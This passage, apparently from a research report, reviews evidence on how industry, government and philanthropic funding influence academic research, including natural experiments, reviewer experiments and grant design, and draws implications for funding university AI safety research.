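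Citing four people familiar with the matter, *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of the company's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, reportedly told colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous research and acting as an advocate for the company.

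OpenAI said that its economists do rigorous work to help the public and policymakers understand AI's effects, and that it had expanded the team. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid difficult subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should also build solutions. Unlike the Meta case, this one has no published report by an outside observer, and the account rests largely on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence.

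Only OpenAI has complete records of what people ask ChatGPT to do. If it releases the reassuring results and withholds the worrying ones, academics who build on its papers will start from a biased picture, even if they have taken no money from the company.

These cases show that company influence can occur, but not how common it is. Suppose companies have 1,000 research agreements with universities and journalists have reported problems with three. The rate of problems is 0.3 percent if those are the only ones, but 15 percent if journalists hear about only one in fifty. Journalists rarely report on collaborations that go smoothly, or on researchers who drop an idea because they expect the company to refuse it.

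### The terms that matter in an agreement

Universities have no common standard for agreements with companies. A reporter for the McGraw Center's *Public Universities Get an Education in Private Industry* asked several academic associations and officials at more than a dozen universities, and none knew of one. The American Association of University Professors publishes recommendations but does not track which universities adopt them. The protection a researcher gets therefore depends largely on what her university negotiates.

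In the opinion paper *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, Kirkham (2022) objects to universities adding their own money to company grants. If a company gives $20,000 towards a doctoral student who costs $91,000 a year, and the department pays the rest, the company can shape a project while covering less than a quarter of its cost. He would charge high overheads on company grants and spend the proceeds on subjects that companies are unlikely to fund. He also proposes that independent reviewers choose the projects without knowing who applied. That would stop a company from rewarding its friends, though it could still decide which subjects to open for applications.

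Public grants can also give companies a say, because some funders favour applicants who already have a company partner. Kirkham suggests finding the partner after the funder has chosen the winners. At the industry–university centres described earlier, by contrast, companies select the projects.

Publication rights need more precise wording than a promise of academic freedom. A company can reasonably ask to remove customers' personal data or a trade secret from a paper. The risk comes from giving it a right to approve the text or to review it without a deadline. A better clause might give the company 30 days to identify confidential details and then let the researcher publish, whatever her conclusions. The researcher needs the clause before she starts, because she will have much less bargaining power once she has an unwelcome result.

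The problem Wagner identified at Meta was that the company controlled the data, which even a perfect publication clause would not have changed. An agreement can require the company to provide a full list of the relevant records, let academics run their own analyses in a secure setting, and preserve the data so that others can check the results. By contrast, researchers often sign confidentiality agreements to gain access to a company, which Young and colleagues say leaves gaps in what the public can learn about how companies develop software.

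Kirkham would go further and give any qualified academic a right to examine large companies' systems, through an independent process that protects trade secrets. Until then, he wants conferences and journals to refuse papers that depend on a resource other researchers could not fairly obtain. Such a rule would weaken companies' power to favour friendly academics, but a strict version might have kept the Meta studies from appearing, leaving the public knowing less about the platforms.

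The option to renew funding can give a company influence over research even if the contract gives it no control. In October 2026 Mace AI, a company that tests AI agents for weaknesses, agreed to fund a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of Virginia. *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*, from the UVA School of Data Science, reports that the support covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed. The university says the gift gives the student time to work on important open problems in interpretability. There is no sign that the company wants anything else, and its business could benefit from research that exposes faults in other companies' agents.

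But a student who needs five years of funding has only one year of it. If she depended on this company for the other four, she would have a reason to produce something it liked by the spring, and she might feel that pressure even if nobody at the company applied any. A sponsor could remove most of the pressure by committing the whole sum at the start. Or the university could promise to support the student if the sponsor leaves, which would cost $364,000 for four years at $91,000 a year. Grants to organisations instead of named researchers, which Kirkham prefers, would also make any one person less dependent on the sponsor.

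Disclosure takes the least effort of any safeguard, but its value is easy to overestimate. Readers who know the sponsor's name still don't know whether the sponsor chose the question, supplied the data or edited the draft. In 2022 the fairness conference added an optional form for describing the funder's role at every stage of the work. Even full disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, so the National Academies' guidelines for medicine, which Young and colleagues would like computing to learn from, also include independent review, protection for students and selling shares in the company concerned.

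Abdalla and Abdalla want researchers to post their complete funding histories online, and they want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of technology companies. The first proposal would be useful even to someone who rejects the second. With full histories, their study could have classified the remaining 118 of its 267 professors, and later researchers could check whether professors changed topics after a company funded them.

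## Natural experiments on how funding changes research

Funders usually give money to researchers who are already doing well, so almost any grant looks effective if you compare the people who got it with the people who didn't. Suppose grant winners go on to publish four adventurous papers each, while losing applicants publish two. If the winners were publishing three before they applied and the losers two, the grant added at most one paper per winner. The rest of the gap is a selection effect, and the extra paper might be too if the winners were already improving.

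A natural experiment avoids much of this problem by using a change in funding that has nothing to do with the individual researcher, such as a budget cut by Congress. Economists often compare how output changed among researchers who lost money and among those who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. If the researchers who lost money go from ten papers to eight while the others go from ten to eleven, the estimated effect is a loss of three papers. This assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the cut, which economists can partly check by comparing the groups in earlier years.

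Most of the evidence in the studies below comes from biomedicine, and none of the studies is about AI safety. Of the four main studies, two use accidents of government budgeting and two rely on statistical adjustment, a weaker method.

### Long support that tolerates failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammal cells. He took the money and put almost all his effort into the third project, though he would have lost his NIH funding if it had failed. It worked within four years, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

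Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether a funder could make such gambles more common. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that funds individual biologists rather than specific projects. HHMI typically appointed a scientist for five years and renewed the appointment at least once. Its first review was lenient, and a scientist who lost support still got two years of funding to wind down or find another funder. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project with defined results. The NIH was also much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

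HHMI followed its stated policy. It ended about 16 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's recent output helped predict the second decision but not the first.

Because HHMI did not choose scientists at random and the economists had no list of runners-up, they compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Dropping people with no close counterpart in the other group left 69 appointees and 348 prize winners. The economists then estimated each person's probability p of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and weighted each prize winner in proportion to p/(1 − p). A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment therefore counts nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance, which makes the comparison group more similar to the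 appointees.

Estimates of how much HHMI support increased the number of papers in the most-cited 1 percent depend heavily on the method used. The percentages below are converted from the published coefficients.

| Method | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of the two groups | 162% |
| Comparison with the weights | 126% |
| Change over time, without the weights | 44% |
| Change over time, with the weights | 97% |

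Azoulay and colleagues prefer the last method, which also gives a 39 percent increase in papers of all kinds. By that standard, the simple comparison overstates the effect on top papers by about two-thirds.

The appointees also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. This is some of the best evidence that the appointment itself had an effect, because a committee that merely picked rising stars should have ended up with fewer failures. The appointees also changed their subjects more than the prize winners did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores, which fits the explanation that reviewers are cautious, but scientists with HHMI money may have put less work into those applications.

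The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years after appointment, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that reviewed the appointees after 18 months, as the British government plans to do with its new AI laboratories, would have seen no gain.

It is hard to tell which part of HHMI's support mattered, because its scientists got more money and detailed feedback from leading colleagues as well as time and freedom. They did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The committee may also have chosen scientists who were about to try something new anyway, though universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. The economists also warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional researchers.

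### Block funding and competition in Japan

Person-based funding is rare, and most professors choose between project grants and funding from their university. Japan's national universities gave each professorial unit roughly $25,000 a year in block funding, and its members could also compete for project grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh used this system in *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018) to test whether competition makes research more conventional.

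They surveyed authors of papers published between 2001 and 2006 and asked who had paid for each project. About 27 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,399 professors. A project counted as competitive if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university. Outside money included company money, which made up about 8 percent of the average project's funds.

The measure of novelty comes from each paper's list of references. A paper scores highly if it cites journals that other papers seldom cite together. For journals i and j,

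commonness = (actual number of i–j pairs) ÷ (number expected by chance).

Suppose one year's papers contain a million pairs of cited journals, of which 10,000 include a physics journal and 5,000 include a psychology journal. Chance alone would pair the two fields 50 times. If they are paired only five times, the commonness of that pairing is 0.1. For each paper, the researchers took a commonness value near the rarest end of its pairs, then converted it so that a higher score means more novelty.

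Competitive funding produced slightly more novel papers on average than block funding, contrary to the study's hypothesis. The difference was 0.35 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. It depended heavily on the lead researcher's rank and sex. The table gives estimated novelty from separate calculations for rank, relative to senior researchers with block funding, and for sex, relative to men with block funding.

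| Researcher | Mainly block funding | Competitive funding |
|---|---|---|
| Associate or full professor | 0 | +0.60 |
| Assistant professor | +0.71 | +0.37 |
| Man | 0 | +0.40 |
| Woman | +0.28 | −0.27 |

Assistant professors did more novel work with block funding than with competitive grants, while the reverse was true for more senior researchers. The result for women is less certain, because women led only 5 percent of the papers and the difference was not statistically significant under other definitions of competitive funding. The estimate for researchers outside Japan's seven most prestigious universities was in the same direction but too uncertain to be strong evidence.

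Wang and colleagues tried to separate how competition selects ideas from how it changes the research by asking whether each project had gone as planned. If it had, the grant probably did not change the research, so any difference in novelty should come mostly from which ideas won money. Competitive funding's overall novelty advantage was about the same whether or not projects changed course, which suggests that panels picked more novel ideas but the funding did not make researchers more creative. For assistant professors, the novelty penalty relative to their seniors was 0.79 points in projects that went as planned and 2.06 in those that changed. Competition may therefore have screened out their bolder ideas and made them more cautious once they had the money. The researchers admit this test rests on "some perhaps heroic assumptions".

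Professors in the survey chose which ideas to send to a panel, so it is not a natural experiment. Junior researchers may have kept their unusual ideas for block funding because they expected reviewers to reject those ideas, although that would still be an effect of the competition. Unusual references are also an imperfect sign of open-ended work. A paper with a new theory of honesty in AI models would score poorly if it cited only machine learning journals.

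### When private money replaces federal money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science research from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were giving universities more. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) tests whether private money has the same effects as federal money, and comes closest to directly testing a shift towards company funding. It combines grant and payroll records from 22 US universities for 2001 to 2017 with tax, patent and publication data.

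They looked for narrow federal programmes whose spending fell by at least 40 percent in a single year and later recovered. A temporary fall is unlikely to mean that a subject had run out of good ideas. Agencies often made such cuts because of an unexpected shortfall, sometimes after Congress had reserved money for something unrelated. They found 61 programmes with such a cut and 210 that never had one. About 1,300 people, including students and staff, had relied on the first group for more than half of their funding, and 16,700 had relied on the second to the same extent.

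After a cut, a researcher's total funding fell by 14 percent. Federal money fell by more than that, but private money rose by 29 percent in fields that received any. The research then changed in three ways:

- Publications fell by about 15 percent, with the losses concentrated in basic research, highly cited papers and leading journals.
- The chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, from a low average of 0.23 percent a year, but the extra patents were less cited and useful in fewer fields.
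- The chance of founding or joining a brand-new high-tech company fell by about 80 percent, from a similarly low average.

Only people without a recent grant showed these effects. That supports a causal interpretation, because they were the ones who needed new money when the cut came.

Babina and colleagues considered three explanations. A simple loss of resources should have reduced patents as well as papers, and a move from basic to applied work should have produced more start-ups, not fewer. They therefore favoured the third explanation, which was ownership of the results. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, whereas company contracts often give the sponsor broad rights to them. More than 40 percent of company-owned patents belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6 percent expected by chance.

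These findings fit James Evans's warning, from his study of plant genetics, that too much company money could reduce a field's theoretical depth. They are stronger evidence on this point than his because they come from tracking the same researchers over time.

But the researchers lost money and changed funders at the same time, so the study cannot fully separate the two effects. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version by Babina, He and colleagues, came closer to separating them by estimating the effect of the federal share of a researcher's funding. It found that a higher federal share made people more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company, while a higher private share had the opposite effects.

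The data have other gaps that matter for AI safety. The study counts non-profits as well as companies as "private" funders. Its publication records cover only biomedicine, although its patent and start-up records also include computer scientists. The study measures how basic a paper is, but not whether the paper's subject suits the sponsor.

The effects of temporary cuts may also understate those of a permanent one. US military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Gross reports in *Retreating from Science* that early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 became more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many went to industry. Universities also trained fewer PhDs, which would leave a field with fewer people able to use new funding later.

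Even a delay in funding can harm research. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed while they waited for renewal. Over the two years around the delay, their monthly spending fell by more than 20 percent on average and by more than 90 percent at its lowest point. Most of the cuts came from paying staff less or employing fewer of them. Scientists with other grants could protect their staff better, so delays do the most harm to small groups with one funder.

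### The price of a new topic

A funder that wants more safety research can support people who already do it or pay others to switch to it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the NIH's targeted calls, which set aside money for particular topics, to estimate the cost of switching. He studied which scientists applied to which calls, allowing for the effect of expected competition on their decisions. According to the American Economic Association's summary, scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work.

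The best-known estimate comes from the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small difference in practice, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published article's abstract says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding", so the earlier figure is best treated as a rough guide.

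Myers also used the way the NIH divides its budget to study what happens after scientists win grants. Panels organized by scientific field judge applications, but the applications compete for money within institutes that mostly cover particular diseases. One of two equally good proposals can therefore go unfunded because its institute has less to spend. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers writes that winners published more than comparable applicants who lost, and that their work moved closer to the funder's goals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

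If a fourfold increase equals an extra $1 million, funding rises from about $333,000 to $1.33 million a year. But biomedical laboratories are expensive, and an ordinary NSF grant in computer science is closer to $100,000 a year. For a funder who wants to attract established professors to AI safety, the ratio may therefore be a better guide than the dollar amount. The table applies both measures to the roughly $40 million that philanthropists gave to technical safety research at universities in 2025.

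| | Using the dollar estimate | Using only the fourfold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grant per year | $333,000 | $100,000 |
| Grant needed for a small change of topic | $1.33 million | $400,000 |
| Professors that $40 million a year could attract | 30 | 100 |
| Cost per professor over five years | $6.7 million | $2 million |

The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered grants of up to $267,000 or $375,000 a year, so its largest grants came close to the fourfold ratio. By this estimate, they were about big enough to get a computer scientist to make one small change of topic, which might be from attacks on image recognition to attacks on chatbots. They were probably too small to get a database researcher to study how people could check the honesty of a system more capable than themselves.

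Most of the money would still pay for research. A grant of $400,000 a year supports about four doctoral students at $91,000 each, and they may stay in the field after their professor returns to an old subject. Students have not yet built a career around one topic, so funding them directly may be a cheaper way to bring in new people. With the $1 million a year in Myers's draft, a funder could support about 11 students. It would also need supervisors who already know the subject, and they are harder to recruit quickly.

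Myers found that more productive scientists pursued targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the extra expense of targeting. In his draft, however, he judged the costs and benefits of targeted and open research to be about the same.

These estimates also apply to company funding. If an extra $1 million a year changes an established scientist's direction only slightly, a $20,000 gift is unlikely to make a professor abandon her subject. Differences between professors with and without small company grants are then more likely to reflect selection than an effect of the money. Babina and colleagues cite another health study, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, which also found that researchers' direction responds little to money and market opportunities. But a sponsor can still influence which question a professor asks within her subject, or whether she publishes the answer.

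### What should carry over to AI safety

Of these findings, the harm from unstable funding should apply best to AI safety research. University safety groups, like the laboratories in Tham's study, spend most of their money on people, and a student who leaves during a funding gap may not return. AI companies pay about three times a professor's salary, so a cut today could push more young researchers into industry than the military cuts did in the 1970s.

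Long, flexible support should also encourage bolder work in AI safety, though perhaps not to the same degree. The HHMI study covers some of the most accomplished young biologists in the United States, whereas safety funders also want to support people with no record in the field. Safety researchers may also get results sooner, since many AI experiments take days and breeding a line of mice takes months, though new theories are no quicker to develop. The Japanese results suggest giving flexible money to assistant professors first, because their work seems to lose the most novelty when they have to compete for funding.

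The patent results are much less relevant, because safety researchers publish most of their work openly and seldom patent it. A company could still control the results of a safety project through access to its models, confidentiality agreements or delays to publication, but patents can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Much of the private money in academic AI safety also comes from philanthropists, who have little reason to want to own the results, so replacing an NSF grant with one from Coefficient Giving is different from replacing it with drug company funding.

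Myers's estimate may be too high for AI. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and staff, while a computer scientist can download an open model. Research on Google's free model BERT grew rapidly, which suggests that access to a useful model can change what academics study at far less cost than grants. However, many of the researchers who studied BERT probably already worked on language.

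Two recent disruptions could provide evidence from AI itself. When a professor leaves for a company, researchers could compare the later topics of her students with those of similar students whose supervisors stayed. They would have to account for the possibility that companies hire professors in commercially promising subjects, whose students might have moved towards industry anyway. The US government's termination of research grants in 2025 could show whether academics who lost public money turned to companies and changed topics. This evidence would be most useful where officials ended grants for reasons unrelated to the research subject. If officials targeted particular subjects, researchers might abandon those subjects to avoid another termination, even without an offer from a company.

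## Controlled experiments on reviewers and applicants

Suppose a panel can fund one more grant and has two proposals left. The first has a 10 percent chance of a result worth 100, and the second has an 80 percent chance of a result worth 8. Their expected values are 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. A panel that insists on a likely success will fund the second proposal and give up more than a third of the expected value.

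The panel's caution is understandable, because if it funded ten of the risky proposals, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten failed. With 60 grants, the number in the Alignment Project, that chance drops below 1 in 500, so a large funder can take risks that would be reckless for a small one. This calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which might not hold in AI safety if many of them rely on the same belief about how models work.

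The choice also depends on an estimate that nobody can check. If the risky proposal's true chance of success is 6 percent, its expected value is only 6 and the panel was right to reject it. In *Uncertainty and Risktaking in Science*, Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan distinguish high-risk projects from projects whose evaluation involves ambiguity or radical uncertainty. Projects on how people could check the honesty of a system more capable than they are belong in the second group.

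Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, wrote that there is unusually wide agreement that peer review punishes risk-taking. Grant records seem to support this view. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) covers more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and reports that risky ones were renewed at markedly lower rates. But reviewers can see how a project went before deciding whether to renew it, and some risky projects will have deserved to end. Experiments can better separate a penalty for risk from a justified response to poor results, though the experiments below come from medicine, energy and science in general, not from AI safety.

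### How reviewers score unfamiliar ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases. The top 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million in later research grants. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school as reviewers, including some who had never worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals. No reviewer knew who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

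Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Those whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose expertise was furthest from it. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this difference is a causal effect of expertise. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults, and they found no sign that evaluators were marking down rivals.

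This could matter to a small field that competes for general science funding. If a funder sends safety proposals to safety specialists but sends proposals in a broader subject to reviewers from neighbouring areas, the safety proposals will tend to score lower even when they are equally good.

To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords and then counted the keyword pairs that no earlier paper had combined. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs. If six of them are new, its novelty is 9 percent. A little novelty helped, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored clearly worse. A straight line fitted through all the scores puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, but it fits poorly because scores first rise and then fall as novelty increases.

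The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise because researchers can randomize who evaluates a proposal but not how novel it is. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the applicant's publication record, the proposal's length and other features, which they could do for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

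That possibility is the best argument for cautious reviewers. Suppose only one novel proposal in ten is sound, and the sound ones have the 10 percent chance of a result worth 100. A novel proposal picked at random is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, far less than the safe project's 6.4. Reviewers who mark down everything unfamiliar will be right nine times in ten, but they will also reject the sound proposal, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. A funder that only added points for novelty would mostly fund unsound research. It needs reviewers who can tell which novel proposals are sound, and the experiment's results are discouraging about whether they can. If evaluators had recognised novel proposals as long shots, some might have scored them very high and others very low, but scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than those for conventional ones.

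### How reviewers treat disagreement

Many panels let reviewers see one another's opinions before settling on a score. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, an early version of a paper by Lane and colleagues, describes how they tested the effect of this in two more grant competitions. The competitions involved 97 projects and 369 evaluators from seven universities. The researchers showed evaluators other reviewers' scores, which they varied to be higher or lower than the evaluator's own, and recorded who changed their minds.

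Low scores had more influence than high ones. Evaluators who could influence each other focused more on a proposal's weaknesses than its strengths, according to a passage from the study quoted on Roberto's blog. Lane and colleagues concluded that reviewers worry more about funding a bad project than about missing a good one. In the opening example, the 90 percent chance of failure would therefore count for more in discussion than the size of the possible benefit.

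A single negative review can greatly reduce a proposal's chance of funding, even without discussion. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) cites research by Jerrim and de Vries in which one such review cut that chance from about 55 percent to 25 percent, even when the other reviewers liked the proposal.

Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists would treat disagreement among reviewers differently if they made the final decision themselves. The NIH mainly ranks proposals by their average score, which throws away information about how much the reviewers disagreed. In the study, 313 biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants ranked sets of four projects. Each project came with a real title and abstract and invented scores from a panel of 30 reviewers. The researchers varied the average score and the amount of disagreement.

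The scientists cared most about the average score, but they also preferred projects that divided the panel. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). For example, scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 have the same average as four scores of 6, but their variance is 5 rather than 0. A project with no variance would need an average of 6.5 to be equally attractive.

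Scientists whose own work was close to the project found disagreement most appealing, while those far from the subject gave it almost no weight. This complicates the finding in Boudreau's experiment that specialists are harsh reviewers. Specialists may find more faults in a proposal but also better understand why a flawed one could be worth funding.

In a separate experiment, Carson and colleagues asked 250 scientists to choose four projects out of ten, then told them the budget had been cut. The project they dropped tended to be more controversial than the ones they kept. When the researchers instead offered money for a fifth project, participants did not favour controversial ones. If panels behave the same way, the NSF's recent losses may have made its reviewers more cautious, and restoring the money would not automatically reverse that.

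Scientists in these experiments gave high and low scores about equal weight, which seems to contradict Lane's result, but the tasks were different. Lane's evaluators were revising their own scores after seeing someone else's, while Carson's participants were choosing between projects with every score in view. A funder could therefore collect scores before reviewers talk and give the full set to whoever decides. It could also use disagreement only to break ties, a modest reform that Carson and colleagues suggest would come close to what scientists want.

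Using these preferences in place of a simple average would change only about 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent if the funder followed the specialists. The preferences are also hypothetical, and none of the scientists had to defend a failed project afterwards. Only 9 percent of those contacted took part. The experiment did not test whether controversial projects produce better science. Franzoni and Stephan were running a related trial of decision rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation when Carson and colleagues published their paper.

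### What applicants would do with a longer grant

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess the results that reviewers of a finished paper can judge. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) uses this difference to explain why researchers so often propose low-risk work. Applicants adapt to the guesswork, so a panel may reject few bold ideas because it receives few. Funders could get around this by changing what researchers want to do once they have money, for instance by giving them more time.

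Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested that idea on 4,175 professors in all major fields at about 150 American universities. Each professor imagined a grant they could spend on any research project. The researchers randomly set its value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

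The table converts their estimates into two concrete changes: extending a grant from three years to five and doubling its value.

| Change in research | Share choosing it | Effect of five years instead of three | Effect of twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +0.9 points | +1.8 points |
| Take more risk | 53% | +0.6 points | +1.2 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −2.9 points | −1.7 points |
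| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | +0.9 points | −0.2 points |

Only three of these effects remain clear after allowing for the number of comparisons. Longer grants and larger grants each made speed less of a priority, and larger grants went towards projects already under way. Longer grants did not make professors as a whole noticeably more willing to take risks.

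Extending grants from three years to five did affect tenured professors, raising their willingness to take risks by about five percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that job security and long grants work best together. An assistant professor who comes up for tenure in four years cannot risk a six-year project that may fail, even if her funder is willing to wait. A long grant to a junior researcher for an open-ended safety question may therefore need a matching promise of job security from her university.

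Professors offered larger hypothetical grants were somewhat more likely to expand their existing work and less likely to try something new. This is compatible with Myers's earlier estimate that a large sum can persuade researchers to change topic slightly, because those NIH grants were reserved for particular topics and the hypothetical ones had no conditions. A funder that gives an established laboratory a large unrestricted grant may mostly get more of the same research.

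### Changing researchers or changing who applies

Myers and Tham calculate that changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, 15 to 30 percent, would alter the chance of choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. This weakens the claim that grant design changes what a given researcher does. If short grants were forcing many professors into narrow projects, far more of them should have said they would take risks when offered several more years.

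The experiment varied only money and time, and every imaginary grant came with complete freedom over the topic, so it does not weaken every version of the claim. None of the grants involved milestones, required demonstrations or the threat of losing support after a failure. AI Forge, for example, combines a one-year limit with a fixed list of challenges and a final demonstration, and the survey did not test how researchers would respond if all three were removed. The HHMI appointments, which seemed to produce much bolder biology, also gave people with secure careers a package of money, freedom and tolerance of failure. That package could have a large effect even if grant length alone has a small one.

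The survey has other limits. Only 3.3 percent of the professors contacted completed it, although they resembled the rest in grants and publications. Respondents may also have misjudged how they would behave. Because everyone had to choose exactly two changes, the answers show professors' priorities rather than how much risk they would take overall.

Grant design can still change research by changing who gets the money. Myers and Tham asked the same professors to imagine a donor offering a shorter grant of a stated size or a longer one, and to name the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. They modelled a grant's value to a researcher as

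value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where A is the amount, D is the length in years, α is how much the researcher values grants in general, and γ is the weight on money relative to time. Their estimate of γ was 0.77, so a 1 percent increase in money was worth more than three times as much as a 1 percent increase in length. By this formula, a professor offered $500,000 over three years would give up about $95,000 to have six years instead.

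Researchers differed from the average in ways that affect who applies. Longer grants appealed most to researchers who needed less equipment, found it harder to raise money elsewhere, and were more averse to risk. A long but modest grant would suit a theorist who studies when a model will be honest more than a group that trains large models. It might also attract cautious people who want security, which is a problem for a funder that lengthened its grants to encourage risky research.

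An invented example shows why selection can matter more than treatment. If 30 of a programme's 100 grant holders would pursue an open-ended question, better terms that make each grant holder two percentage points more likely to do so raise the number to 32. If the new terms attract a different pool of applicants, half of whom already want to work on such questions, the number rises to 50 even if nobody changes their mind. Myers and Tham think selection is probably the larger effect, but they measured preferences and did not observe real applications. Wang's Japanese survey of actual projects gives some support for this view, though less clearly for assistant professors.

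### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. Its reviewers reject 60, and it draws 20 winners from the remaining 40. A novel proposal ranked 30th would have had no chance under an ordinary ranking, but now has a 50 percent chance. If reviewers disliked its novelty enough to rank it 45th, it would still be rejected before the draw.

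Boudreau's experiment shows why a proposal's exact rank may not deserve much trust. Differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in evaluators' scores. Ranking proposals by the scores of the closest specialists, instead of the average of all evaluators, moved each proposal by an average of 32 places out of 150. If two sensible ranking methods differ that much, a lottery among proposals near the cutoff loses little. But specialists seemed especially good at telling the best proposals apart, so including those proposals in the lottery would discard the specialists' most useful judgements. A funder could avoid this by awarding the top few grants outright and drawing lots for the others.

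Lotteries would also help distinguish the effect of a grant from the effect of how recipients were selected. Only chance separates the winners of a draw from the losers, so systematic differences in what they later study can be attributed to the grant. If the Alignment Project had chosen even its last 20 winners at random from 40 acceptable proposals, researchers could now compare the two groups to see whether the money changed what people studied, though with so few people they would detect only a large effect.

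### Trusting one person's judgement

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency for energy technology, collects reviews but lets programme directors recommend projects despite poor reviews. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that the law gives directors this discretion instead of relying strictly on reviewers' scores. Directors serve renewable three-year terms, so they have less reason than career officials to build a record of safe choices.

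Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to study how directors used this freedom. They examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and identified which ones each programme would have funded if it had chosen those with the highest average scores. About 55 percent of the 165 completed projects in their data would not have been funded under that rule.

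An extra point of average reviewer score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance that directors would select a proposal. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose the ones that reviewers disagreed about, as Carson's scientists did. Having at least one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while a hostile one did little harm. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the scores. Some foundations allow for disagreement among reviewers with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the others dislike.

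The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and business activity. This is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for publications is compatible with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to publish to 9 points more likely. Projects with one very low score were less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney could not see what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, and a few years is too short to judge research meant to transform an energy system. Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

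When a programme director has discretion over funding, the choice of projects reflects one person's taste rather than a group's caution. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) recommends this model, in which directors also design the programme, for mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme also depends on one director's view. ARPA-E partly offsets its reliance on individual directors by holding an open competition every three years. According to Executive Gov, the agency's head said on the news programme *Government Matters* that the competition lets it discover areas it "had no idea existed".

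## What researchers and funders say

Most academics in natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, think companies have too much say over their field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in the field whether they agreed that "Private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field." Of those who took a side, 74 percent agreed, including 82 percent of academics and 58 percent of company staff.

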